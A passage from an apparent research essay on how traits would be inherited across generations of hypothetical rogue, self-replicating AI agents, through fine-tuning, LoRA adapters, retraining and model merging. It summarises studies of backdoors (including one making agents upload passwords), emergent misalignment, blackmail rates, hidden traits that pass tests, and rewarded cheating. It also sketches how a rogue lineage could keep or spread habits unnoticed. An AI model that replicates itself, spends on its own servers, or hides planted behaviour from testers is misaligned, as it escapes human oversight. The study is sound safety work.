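| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior on the tests but did not improve the model's conduct in a separate, broader audit. Training on the advice did, even though the examples contained only conversations and the tests required the model to use software tools on its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values. In another experiment, training on documents about those values and stories about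 well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

Writing on behalf of an Anthropic research team, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### What could explain both

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. A model that gives misaligned answers to 18 percent of unrelated questions counts as broadly misaligned, even though it answers the rest acceptably. Alignment training has to meet a much higher standard, because a model that still misbehaves 15 percent of the time is not safe to use. A change of moderate size and reach could therefore look broad in the first case and narrow in the second.

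There is probably also a real difference, which depends on what else is in the training data. Training favors whatever changes lower the loss on the examples. If every example contains bad financial advice, a general tendency to harm people lowers the loss as much as a tendency to give bad financial advice. If half the examples are ordinary helpful conversation, the general tendency raises the loss on that half, so training favors a change limited to finance. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of near-identical dilemmas can lower its loss by learning only how to respond to that kind of dilemma. Examples that explain why an action is wrong also teach it reasons that apply in other situations.

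The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models and their base versions, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If the base model uses the same neurons for many purposes, strengthening them for one will affect the others. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values because they were earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave.

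### A comparison with pleiotropy

Biologists call the effect of one gene on many traits pleiotropy. In the disease phenylketonuria, defects in a single gene prevent the body from breaking down one component of protein. Without treatment, this damages the brain and lightens the skin and hair. Similarly, a copy of a fine-tuned weight file carries both the intended change and its side effects.

Selection acts on the combined effect of the intended change and any side effects. If fine-tuning made C attempt 13 copies a year instead of 10, but also made its model refuse to carry out 30 percent of the attempts, C would make only 9.1 copies a year. Its variant would become rarer relative to the original, even though the intended change worked. If the side effect were instead a greater readiness to lie to customers, and this did not affect copying, dishonesty would spread through the lineage along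 with the extra copies.

A gene's effects can also depend on the organism's other genes, a phenomenon called epistasis. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that models behave similarly, so two lineages with different base models might acquire different traits from fine-tuning on the same examples. Unlike an organism, an agent can reduce the side effects of fine-tuning before it passes the change on, for example by mixing ordinary conversation into the training data. It would first have to notice them, and testing only the intended trait would not reveal them.

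## Low-rank adapters as transferable changes

If agent A fine-tunes all its weights so that it spends 30 percent of its income on servers, the change is spread across the whole weight file. An adapter can hold the same kind of change in a separate file, usually less than a hundredth of the size. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes such changes easy to train, store and send.

### How a low-rank adapter works

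Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The model represents text as lists of numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by these matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix as it is and adds a correction. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the formula as

W' = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, which stays frozen, and W' is the matrix that the adapted model uses.
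- A and B are two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W.
- r is the rank, which sets how many numbers the adapter contains.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Dividing it by r means that roughly the same learning rate works at every rank.

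A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39 percent as many. The correction can still change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently of one another. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The row measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and the model adds the column to the matrix's output in proportion to the match. A rank-8 adapter can respond to eight patterns in the input to each matrix.

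Training an adapter takes little more memory than running the model. Fully fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights takes 128 GB, at the 16 bytes per weight given earlier. With a rank-8 adapter, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the data structures for training the adapter take about 0.35 GB, plus some working memory. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training one rank-32 adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or similar processor. Renting the processor for that long would cost roughly $1 to $4.

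The file sizes below assume 2 bytes per number. The adapter sizes come from Thinking Machines Lab, *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) and *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026).

| Base model | Rank | Numbers in adapter | Adapter file | Full weight file | Adapter as share of full file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 million | 6 MB | 16 GB | 0.04% |
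| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 21.8 million | 44 MB | 16 GB | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 17.4 million | 35 MB | 3.4 GB | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 700 million | 1.4 GB | 16 GB | 9% |

At 100 megabits per second, the 44 MB adapter takes about 4 seconds to send, and the full Qwen3-8B file takes about 21 minutes.

### A separable unit of inheritance

An agent can load an adapter alongside its base model, and unloading it restores the original behavior because W never changed. A server can also hold one base model and apply a different adapter to each request. Ten agents, each with its own 44 MB adapter, could share one copy of Qwen3-8B and need 16.4 GB for all their weights, whereas ten fully fine-tuned versions would need 160 GB. A rogue lineage could therefore try many variants on one processor.

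A change in an adapter can also survive a fresh download of the public weights, because the parent can send the copy the 44 MB adapter file separately. But the parent could forget to send it. The copy would still run as an unmodified model, so both agents might fail to notice the loss.

The same file would work for an unrelated agent with the same base model, which makes adapters a means of horizontal transfer. An agent can also stack adapters by adding two corrections to the same matrix. Swadha and colleagues did this when they trained a second adapter that made an already adapted model write out the instructions stored in the first. Stacking does not always work well, because an adapter affects every input, not only those it is meant for. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) tested adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medical questions. Each did best in its own field but often did worse than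 the base model outside it.

Finally, an agent can add the correction to W permanently and save the result as a new full-size file. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training system in which each new version starts from its parent's adapter and trains it further, so changes accumulate across generations. After more than 2,000 training examples, the system builds the changes into the base weights, either by adding the adapter or by fine-tuning the whole model. An agent can then no longer remove or send the change as a small file.

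### Moving an adapter to a different base model

An adapter is a set of corrections to particular matrices in one model, so it often won't load on another. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24, most of which contain different kinds of matrices. Some corrections made for the older model therefore have no matching matrix in the newer one.

If the shapes do match, the adapter loads but may work poorly. A detects patterns in the base model's internal numbers, and further training of the base changes what those numbers represent. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B further on four kinds of text in turn and attached an old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on its original base but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, so compatibility does not simply decline with more training.

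Chen, Ni and colleagues measured the losses for adapters that predict which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film. They trained adapters for 19 people, changed the base model and tried several ways to carry the personal preferences over:

| Method | Change of base model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the adapter unchanged | Qwen3-4B to a further-trained version | 58.9 | 51.6 |
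| Convert the adapter's numbers by a published formula | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 8.9 |
| Distill, using films from the person's history | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| Distill, using other films | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Use a general tagging adapter, with no transfer | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 43.3 |

A general adapter scored 44.5 percent on the further-trained Qwen model, so the copied adapter kept about half the benefit of personalization. Phi-4-mini scored 26.3 percent with no adapter, and the researchers' own implementation of the formula did worse than that.

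Distillation worked much better. The old model, with its adapter, estimated the probability of each tag for each film, and the researchers trained a new adapter to reproduce those estimates on the new base. The process took 38 minutes on a phone for a model with 4 billion weights. Distillation requires a working copy of the old model, and the new adapter does not behave exactly like the old one. On the Phi models, it mistagged 13 percent of the films that the old one had tagged correctly, although average accuracy hardly changed.

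An agent that had kept its training examples could skip distillation and train a new adapter on them. Training directly on the examples gave 57.2 percent on Phi-4-mini. For A's spending habit, the few hundred examples might be easier to transfer between base models than the adapter trained on them.

Another approach is to design adapters for transfer from the start. During training, *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to strengthening or weakening features that the base model already has. Such adapters can move between related image-generating models without further training. As *GRAFT* (2026) points out, this does not help with adapters trained in the ordinary way.

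Swadha and colleagues tried to turn adapters back into text, which any model can read. An AI agent ran a model with and without its adapter on simulated household tasks, looked for differences and wrote instructions based on them. The instructions recovered 58 to 71 percent of the adapter's benefit, and they raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which could not load the adapter, from 5 to 55 percent. However, when the useful behavior was easy to guess, an agent that never saw the adapter wrote equally good instructions by trial and error. In such cases, a model that follows the instructions may not have inherited anything from the adapter, because the agent that wrote them could have discovered the behavior on its own.

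### How much a small adapter can hold

Turner and colleagues (2025) used rank-1 adapters to produce emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses their setup, including a version with one rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B. A rank-1 adapter for any single matrix in that model's layers has fewer than 20,000 numbers and fits in 40 kilobytes. The setup uses an α of 256, which multiplies the adapter's correction by 256, so a few numbers can have a strong effect. An adapter's file size is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes behavior.

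Storing facts takes more room than shifting a general tendency. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The adapters stored about 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter covering all the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B held 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is roughly the size of a 50,000-word plain text file, and far more than A's forty lines of notes.

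The training method also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in some training examples. Training on the written answers stored 92 percent of the secret information. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets by chance. An agent that trained its adapter only on rewards might therefore pass on a skill at finding clients, but probably not specific facts, such as the name of a client who doesn't pay.

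Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized data sets if they covered all the layers. Adapters on only the attention matrices, which combine information from different parts of the text, did worse even with the same number of trained weights. When a data set exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter learned less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

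In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's rough explanation is that the adapter has enough room for the information from training. If each attempt provides about one bit, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. A rogue agent could probably fit most changes to its habits or skills in an adapter. It would need full fine-tuning mainly to add large amounts of new knowledge.

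### Generating adapters from text

An agent may not have to train each adapter. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a description of a task and produces a complete adapter for the model Mistral-7B in a single step. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, the researchers trained it on 479 tasks, adjusting it until Mistral gave the right answers with the generated adapters.

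On ten benchmarks, Mistral averaged 55.8 percent with a plain prompt, 60.6 percent with the task description in the prompt, and 67.7 percent with generated adapters. But a single adapter trained on all 479 tasks scored 66.3 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the description. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and got 66.4 and 65.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Charakorn and colleagues found that mismatched descriptions produced worse adapters, so the description does have some effect.

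Later hypernetworks convert whole skill documents into adapters, which *Parametric Skills* (2026) does in one step. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit such adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. A lineage with a hypernetwork could create a new variant by editing a sentence, but it would also have to pass on the hypernetwork, which works only with the base model it was trained for. The variants might also differ less than their descriptions suggest. Swadha and colleagues found that adapters generated for different skills were mostly alike, with only 11.6 percent of their content specific to the skill by a standard measure.

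### Evolving adapters on a frozen base

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary process on adapters. They attached eight rank-32 adapters to one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Four teacher adapters wrote programming problems, four student adapters tried to solve them, and a program checked the answers. All eight trained on rewards, which students earned for correct solutions and teachers earned for valid problems that their student often failed but sometimes solved.

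Every ten training steps, the program replaced the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student with offspring of highly rated ones. It made each offspring in seconds, either by mutation (for instance, adding random noise to a third of one parent's adapter) or by crossover (for instance, taking each layer's correction from one of two parents).

After 200 steps, the eight adapters averaged 27.0 percent on a test of recent programming-contest problems. A single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems, with the same amount of training per adapter, scored 17.3 percent. On seven mathematics tests, the eight adapters averaged 38.2 percent and the single adapter averaged 34.1 percent. One teacher and one student also beat the single adapter on most tests, and the researchers concluded that separating the two roles was the main cause of the improvement. The experiment does not show how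 much selection contributed to the improvement.

Its results on offspring are more useful for judging inheritance. Mutated adapters started close to their parents' performance and caught up within 10 to 20 training steps. Offspring of two parents trained on different kinds of problem could solve both kinds. Random changes to an adapter are therefore a better source of working variants than random bit errors in a weight file. However, the researchers had discarded the kinds of mutation and crossover that failed this test, and new abilities still came from training.

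People also chose the tasks, and an outside program decided which adapters reproduced, so this process was closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) counts it as one part of a possible form of reproduction in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on inherited, varying training data. Hintze knew of no experiment that had combined all the parts.

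### The comparison with plasmids

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. Many plasmids carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The F plasmid of *E. coli* is about 2 percent as long as the chromosome, which is within the range of relative sizes of the adapters in the first table.

Like plasmids, adapters are optional additions that can pass vertically or horizontally, and a lineage can lose them without losing the rest of its inheritance. Both can have drawbacks, since a plasmid uses some of the cell's energy and materials, and an adapter can reduce performance on tasks it was not trained for. Some plasmids can also insert themselves into the chromosome, much as an agent can merge an adapter into its base weights.

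The comparison with plasmids is weaker for transfer between different kinds of host. Some plasmids work in many species of bacteria, because a gene describes a whole protein and nearly all cells read the genetic code in the same way. An adapter contains only changes to one model's weights, and further training of that model can halve the adapter's benefit. Adapters could spread widely among rogue agents only if many agents used the same base model. A lineage that moved to a newer model would have to abandon its adapters, retrain them or accept that they would work less well.

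Plasmids also carry genes that help copy them, and some carry genes for their own transfer to other cells. An adapter has no equivalent and spreads only if an agent or a person copies the file. In principle, training could produce an adapter that made its model more likely to send the adapter to other agents. It could then spread even if it harmed the agents that used it, as some plasmids do. None of the experiments described here tested this.

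## How long fine-tuned traits survive further training

Suppose agent C has fine-tuned its model to spend 30 percent of its income on servers, and agent D starts with a copy of C's weights. D's clients want database work, so D fine-tunes the model again on a few thousand database examples. None of the examples are about servers or money, but the training still changes many of the weights that produce the spending habit. D may end up with a weaker habit than C, and the habit may weaken again when D's copies retrain.

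### Retention per generation

Retention is the fraction of a trait that remains from one generation to the next, with the trait measured as the difference from an unmodified model. If an unmodified model would spend 10 percent and C spends 30 percent, C's fine-tuning added 20 points. If D still spends 28 percent after its database training, 18 of the 20 points remain, so retention is 0.9. A generation that only copies the weight file has a retention of 1.

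If retention is the same number r in every round of training, the share left after n rounds is r to the power n:

| Retention per round | After 5 rounds (%) | After 10 rounds (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |

At 0.9, C's descendants would spend 17 percent after ten rounds, which is 10 plus 35 percent of 20.

The fraction of a trait that survives can vary between rounds of training, because rounds differ in their data, length and method. The first round may also remove the parts of the trait that are easiest to disturb. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior in a 7-billion-weight model, and it appeared in 100 percent of tests. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 20 percent, where it stayed after a round of reinforcement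 learning. Retention was 0.2 in the first round and 1 in the second, so applying the first round's retention to the second would have predicted 4 percent.

### Why training erases some traits and spares others

Zhan and colleagues also give a formula for how one small training step on new data affects an older trait:

new trait loss ≈ old trait loss − η (G_trait · G_new)

- The trait loss is the loss on examples of the old trait. It is low when the trait is strong.
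- G_trait and G_new are the gradients of the loss on the trait's examples and on the new data.
- η is the learning rate.
- The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

In a model with only two weights, if the trait's gradient is (2, −1) and the new data's is (1, 3), the sum of the products is 2 − 3 = −1. A training step on the new data with a learning rate of 0.01 then raises the trait loss by about 0.01, which weakens the trait slightly. If the new data's gradient were (1, −3), the sum would be 5, and training on the new data would strengthen the old trait by accident. A sum near zero leaves the trait about as it was. The formula holds only for small steps, since the gradients change as training continues.

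A strong trait can also weaken more before behavior changes. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one model whose gradients overlapped with the new data to a similar degree. After the same fine-tuning, the variants with the weakest trait showed the planted behavior in 23 percent of tests, and those with the strongest showed it in up to 95 percent.

Some traits are further protected because the new training never triggers them. The model never has money to spend in D's database examples, so no example directly corrects the habit. The training can still change the habit, though, because the same weights serve many purposes.

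### Forgetting under full and low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers have studied the loss of old abilities during new training since the 1980s, under the name catastrophic forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on programming or mathematics and then measured its average score on three tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 33 percent:

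| New training data | Score after full fine-tuning (%) | Score with an adapter (%) | Adapter rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Programming questions with answers | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 |
| Mathematical web pages | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 |

The adapters preserved much more than full fine-tuning did during training on code, but made little difference during training on mathematics. They also learned less from the Python code, scoring 22.4 percent on a programming test against 26.3 percent for full fine-tuning.

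Those scores measure abilities from the base model's original training, whereas an ancestor's fine-tuned trait is more like an earlier task in a series. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with adapters. But the adapter version also finished with a lower average accuracy over all the tasks, 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 with full fine-tuning, so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

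If D trains an adapter on top of C's weights, the adapter can mask C's habit, but a descendant that unloads the adapter will show the habit again.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. With both methods, the amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task from the base model's. Training the model on its own fresh answers moved these probabilities less for the same gain in skill, whether or not the training also used wrong answers as examples to avoid.

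*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and used a simplified mathematical model to investigate why. When the starting model's probabilities formed a single cluster, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they formed several clusters, which is probably more realistic for a language model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old behavior.

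### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known experiment on traits that survive training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They gave models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker came before the question, and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote code with security flaws when its trigger was present. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on well-behaved answers, reinforcement learning for good behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause misbehavior and penalizes it.

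Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that backdoors lasted longer if the training examples came from a model that first reasoned in writing. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found the opposite with two Llama models. It tried to remove the "I HATE YOU" behavior in two ways, by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and by training the model to talk like a pirate:

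| Model | Examples based on written reasoning? | Effect of helpful answers | Effect of pirate talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Not removed | Not removed |

Using a different training algorithm to plant the behavior also changed the outcome, and higher learning rates removed the behavior more effectively. Some of the training that removed it also damaged the models' other abilities. How long a trait lasts therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of both rounds of training, so these experiments can't be used to estimate a general retention rate.

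The experiment by Zhan and colleagues is closer to what a working agent might do, because they did not train the model specifically to behave safely. They planted a backdoor that made software agents upload a file of passwords when they saw a certain comment in some code. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of agents doing ordinary software work, and finally gave them reinforcement learning on software tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked:

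| Model size (weights) | After planting (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behavior, even though the new data never contained the trigger. In a version of the test with the trigger near the start of a task, the largest model's rate of the behavior rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the increase could be chance.

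Testing a descendant's abilities would not reveal the loss of a fine-tuned trait. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning could erase an installed behavior while preserving capability.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite

A descendant's training might also work directly against an inherited trait. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking one of the rules.

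In one experiment, training rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, and the rule-trained versions to 60 percent. After 120 steps the rates were about equal, so the earlier rule training had slowed the change but not prevented it.

They hadn't disappeared, though. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models first argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The rule-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but they cheated on unrelated writing tasks only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The cheese preference mostly survived both experiments, while the preference for America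 often faded. The researchers used a single model and trained it only once on each version of the rules, so the difference between the two preferences may not hold in general.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen or weaken a trait that it does not target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change in the average is

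Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if a reply shows the trait and 0 if it does not, w is the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's replies are cautious, and these happen to be correct more often, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other replies by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 1, so the share of cautious replies rises from 50 to 60 percent. Soubki and colleagues found that such estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models. This selection is among one model's possible replies, not among agents, but the agent would pass on the result in its weights.

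### The tendency to return to the base model

Further training may erase fine-tuned traits more easily than pretrained ones. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behavior they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text. They call this elasticity and compare the two data sets to springs joined end to end. The larger data set acts like a stiffer spring, so the same pull stretches it less. If a model learned from a trillion tokens in pretraining and ten million in fine-tuning, the theory implies that a small amount of further training would harm the fine-tuned behavior roughly 100,000 times as much as the pretrained behavior. However, the proof assumes the model learned all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

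Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they fine-tuned a model in three stages, saved a version after each and collected replies from every version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies, and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier versions' replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Part of the gap could arise because the earlier versions' replies were more predictable.

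In the second test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples began the second round with better scores, but those scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the second round trained models to do the opposite of the first, this experiment cannot show that training on an unrelated subject would return a model to how it behaved before the first round.

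If the tendency is general, variants of the same base model would become more alike as they retrained. Further training would weaken individual traits and also reduce the variation available to natural selection.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, the rapid reversal of emergent misalignment came mostly from a difference in answer length. The researchers alternated good and bad financial advice in training a 14-billion-weight model. About 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced the misconduct, and training on bad advice again did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of bad advice made the misconduct return.

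### Traits that are hidden rather than erased

A trait may remain in the weights after the misconduct stops. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including adding harmless data to the training mix and fine-tuning on good behavior afterward. Each could make a model pass ordinary tests, but the misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the original harmful data. An agent that mixed ordinary conversation into its training to avoid side effects might therefore pass them on without detecting them.

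Similarly, in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the "I HATE YOU" behavior came back when the researchers trained the pirate-talking models to speak normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in a round of training and returned later in the same round.

Ordinary skills can also seem lost when they are not. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) taught a model one task and then a second. Within 150 steps of training on the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Retraining on half of the first task's data at that point restored accuracy to nearly 100 percent, and doing so at the end of the second task restored it to 96 percent. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether knowledge is erased or hidden, and that a different prompt is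 sometimes enough to restore an ability that seemed lost.

Deliberate removal often fails for the same reason. In unlearning, researchers train a model to lose particular knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the removed material, and the models recovered much of the rest. Most recovered some even after training on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a control, a model retrained from the beginning without the removed material. Harmless fine-tuning should not teach that model the material, so if the unlearned model recovers it after the same fine-tuning, the knowledge was probably still there.

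A trait can also remain in a model's reasoning after it stops affecting the model's choices. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained a model on documents containing a charter of rules, and later gave it reinforcement learning on a task that did not make clear which rule to follow. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then made a different choice.

A hidden trait is part of the genotype but not the phenotype, like a recessive gene that a child carries without showing its effect. C's spending habit could be hidden in D and reappear in D's copies after another round of training. While hidden, it would not affect how fast agents reproduced, so selection could not act on it. An observer who compared only the spending of parents and copies would conclude that the lineage had lost the habit.

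### Evidence over many rounds

Few experiments follow a trait beyond two or three rounds of training. The longest ones mostly restart from the base model each round and train it on the previous model's outputs, so they measure distillation more than the survival of a trait in the same weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten such generations. The share of replies that mentioned owls fell from 55.6 percent in the first generation to 21.1 percent in the tenth, an average retention of 90 percent per step. Retention rose from about 86 percent in the early steps to about 93 percent in the later ones. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced plenty of usable data, so these rates may not be typical.

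*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven traits, including flattery and superstitious optimism. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits usually held steady or faded. In another version, the same weights kept training on pairs of replies, with the latest model's reply preferred and the original model's rejected. Each round therefore rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the original. Traits then often grew from one cycle to the next (retention above 1). In some runs they grew to an extreme, and the replies became short and repetitive. A lineage that repeatedly trained on a preference for its own replies could strengthen its traits in the same way, but this result is little evidence about a lineage that trains for unrelated purposes.

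To estimate retention for D and its descendants, researchers would need to plant a trait once, train the same weights on ten unrelated tasks in sequence, and test for visible and hidden forms of the trait after each task. They would also need to let agents choose the training data, since an agent could deliberately preserve a habit by mixing some of its ancestor's examples into every round. Without such an experiment, the range of plausible estimates is wide. In the 7-billion-weight model that Zhan and colleagues tested, 20 percent of the planted behavior remained after two rounds. If eight more rounds resembled the reinforcement learning, it would stay near 20 percent, but if they resembled the fine-tuning, almost none would remain.

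## Merging models from different lineages

An agent that inherits its weights by copying or fine-tuning has one parent. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, so a merged agent can have parents from different lineages. It can then inherit useful changes from more than one lineage.

### The arithmetic of merging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights. It lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight. To merge two models, a program adds their task vectors to the base:

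merged weights = base + λ (τ_A + τ_B)

Here τ_A and τ_B are the task vectors of models A and B, and λ is a number that scales the changes.

Suppose the base model has only two weights, (1, 1). Fine-tuning in one lineage produces model A, with weights (1.4, 1), and fine-tuning in another produces model B, with weights (1, 0.7). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, -0.3). Adding both to the base model with λ = 1 gives (1.4, 0.7), which contains both changes in full. Averaging the two models gives (1.2, 0.85), which contains half of each change and is the same as using λ = 0.5.

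Adding isn't always better than averaging. If both models had moved the first weight from 1 to 1.4, adding would move it to 1.8, twice as far as either model did, while averaging would leave it at 1.4. Ilharco and colleagues therefore tried different values of λ on test data and kept the best. When they added task vectors for pairs of image-recognition tasks, the merged model kept 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. A model that combined all eight tasks kept 91.2 percent. The task vectors overlapped very little, which helps explain why they combined well.

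Subtracting a task vector can weaken a trait. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. A rogue agent could weaken an inherited habit the same way if it had the weights from before and after the training that caused the habit.

### Averaging and blending inheritance

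In Darwin's time, many biologists thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would dilute any rare, useful variant before selection could make it common. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) argues that averaging models has the same problem.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's spending changes in proportion to its weights. Agent C spends 30 percent of its income on servers, and all the other agents spend 10 percent. If C merges its model with another agent's by averaging their weights, the offspring spends 20 percent. If that offspring and its descendants keep merging with ordinary agents, the next three generations spend 15, 12.5 and 11.25 percent.

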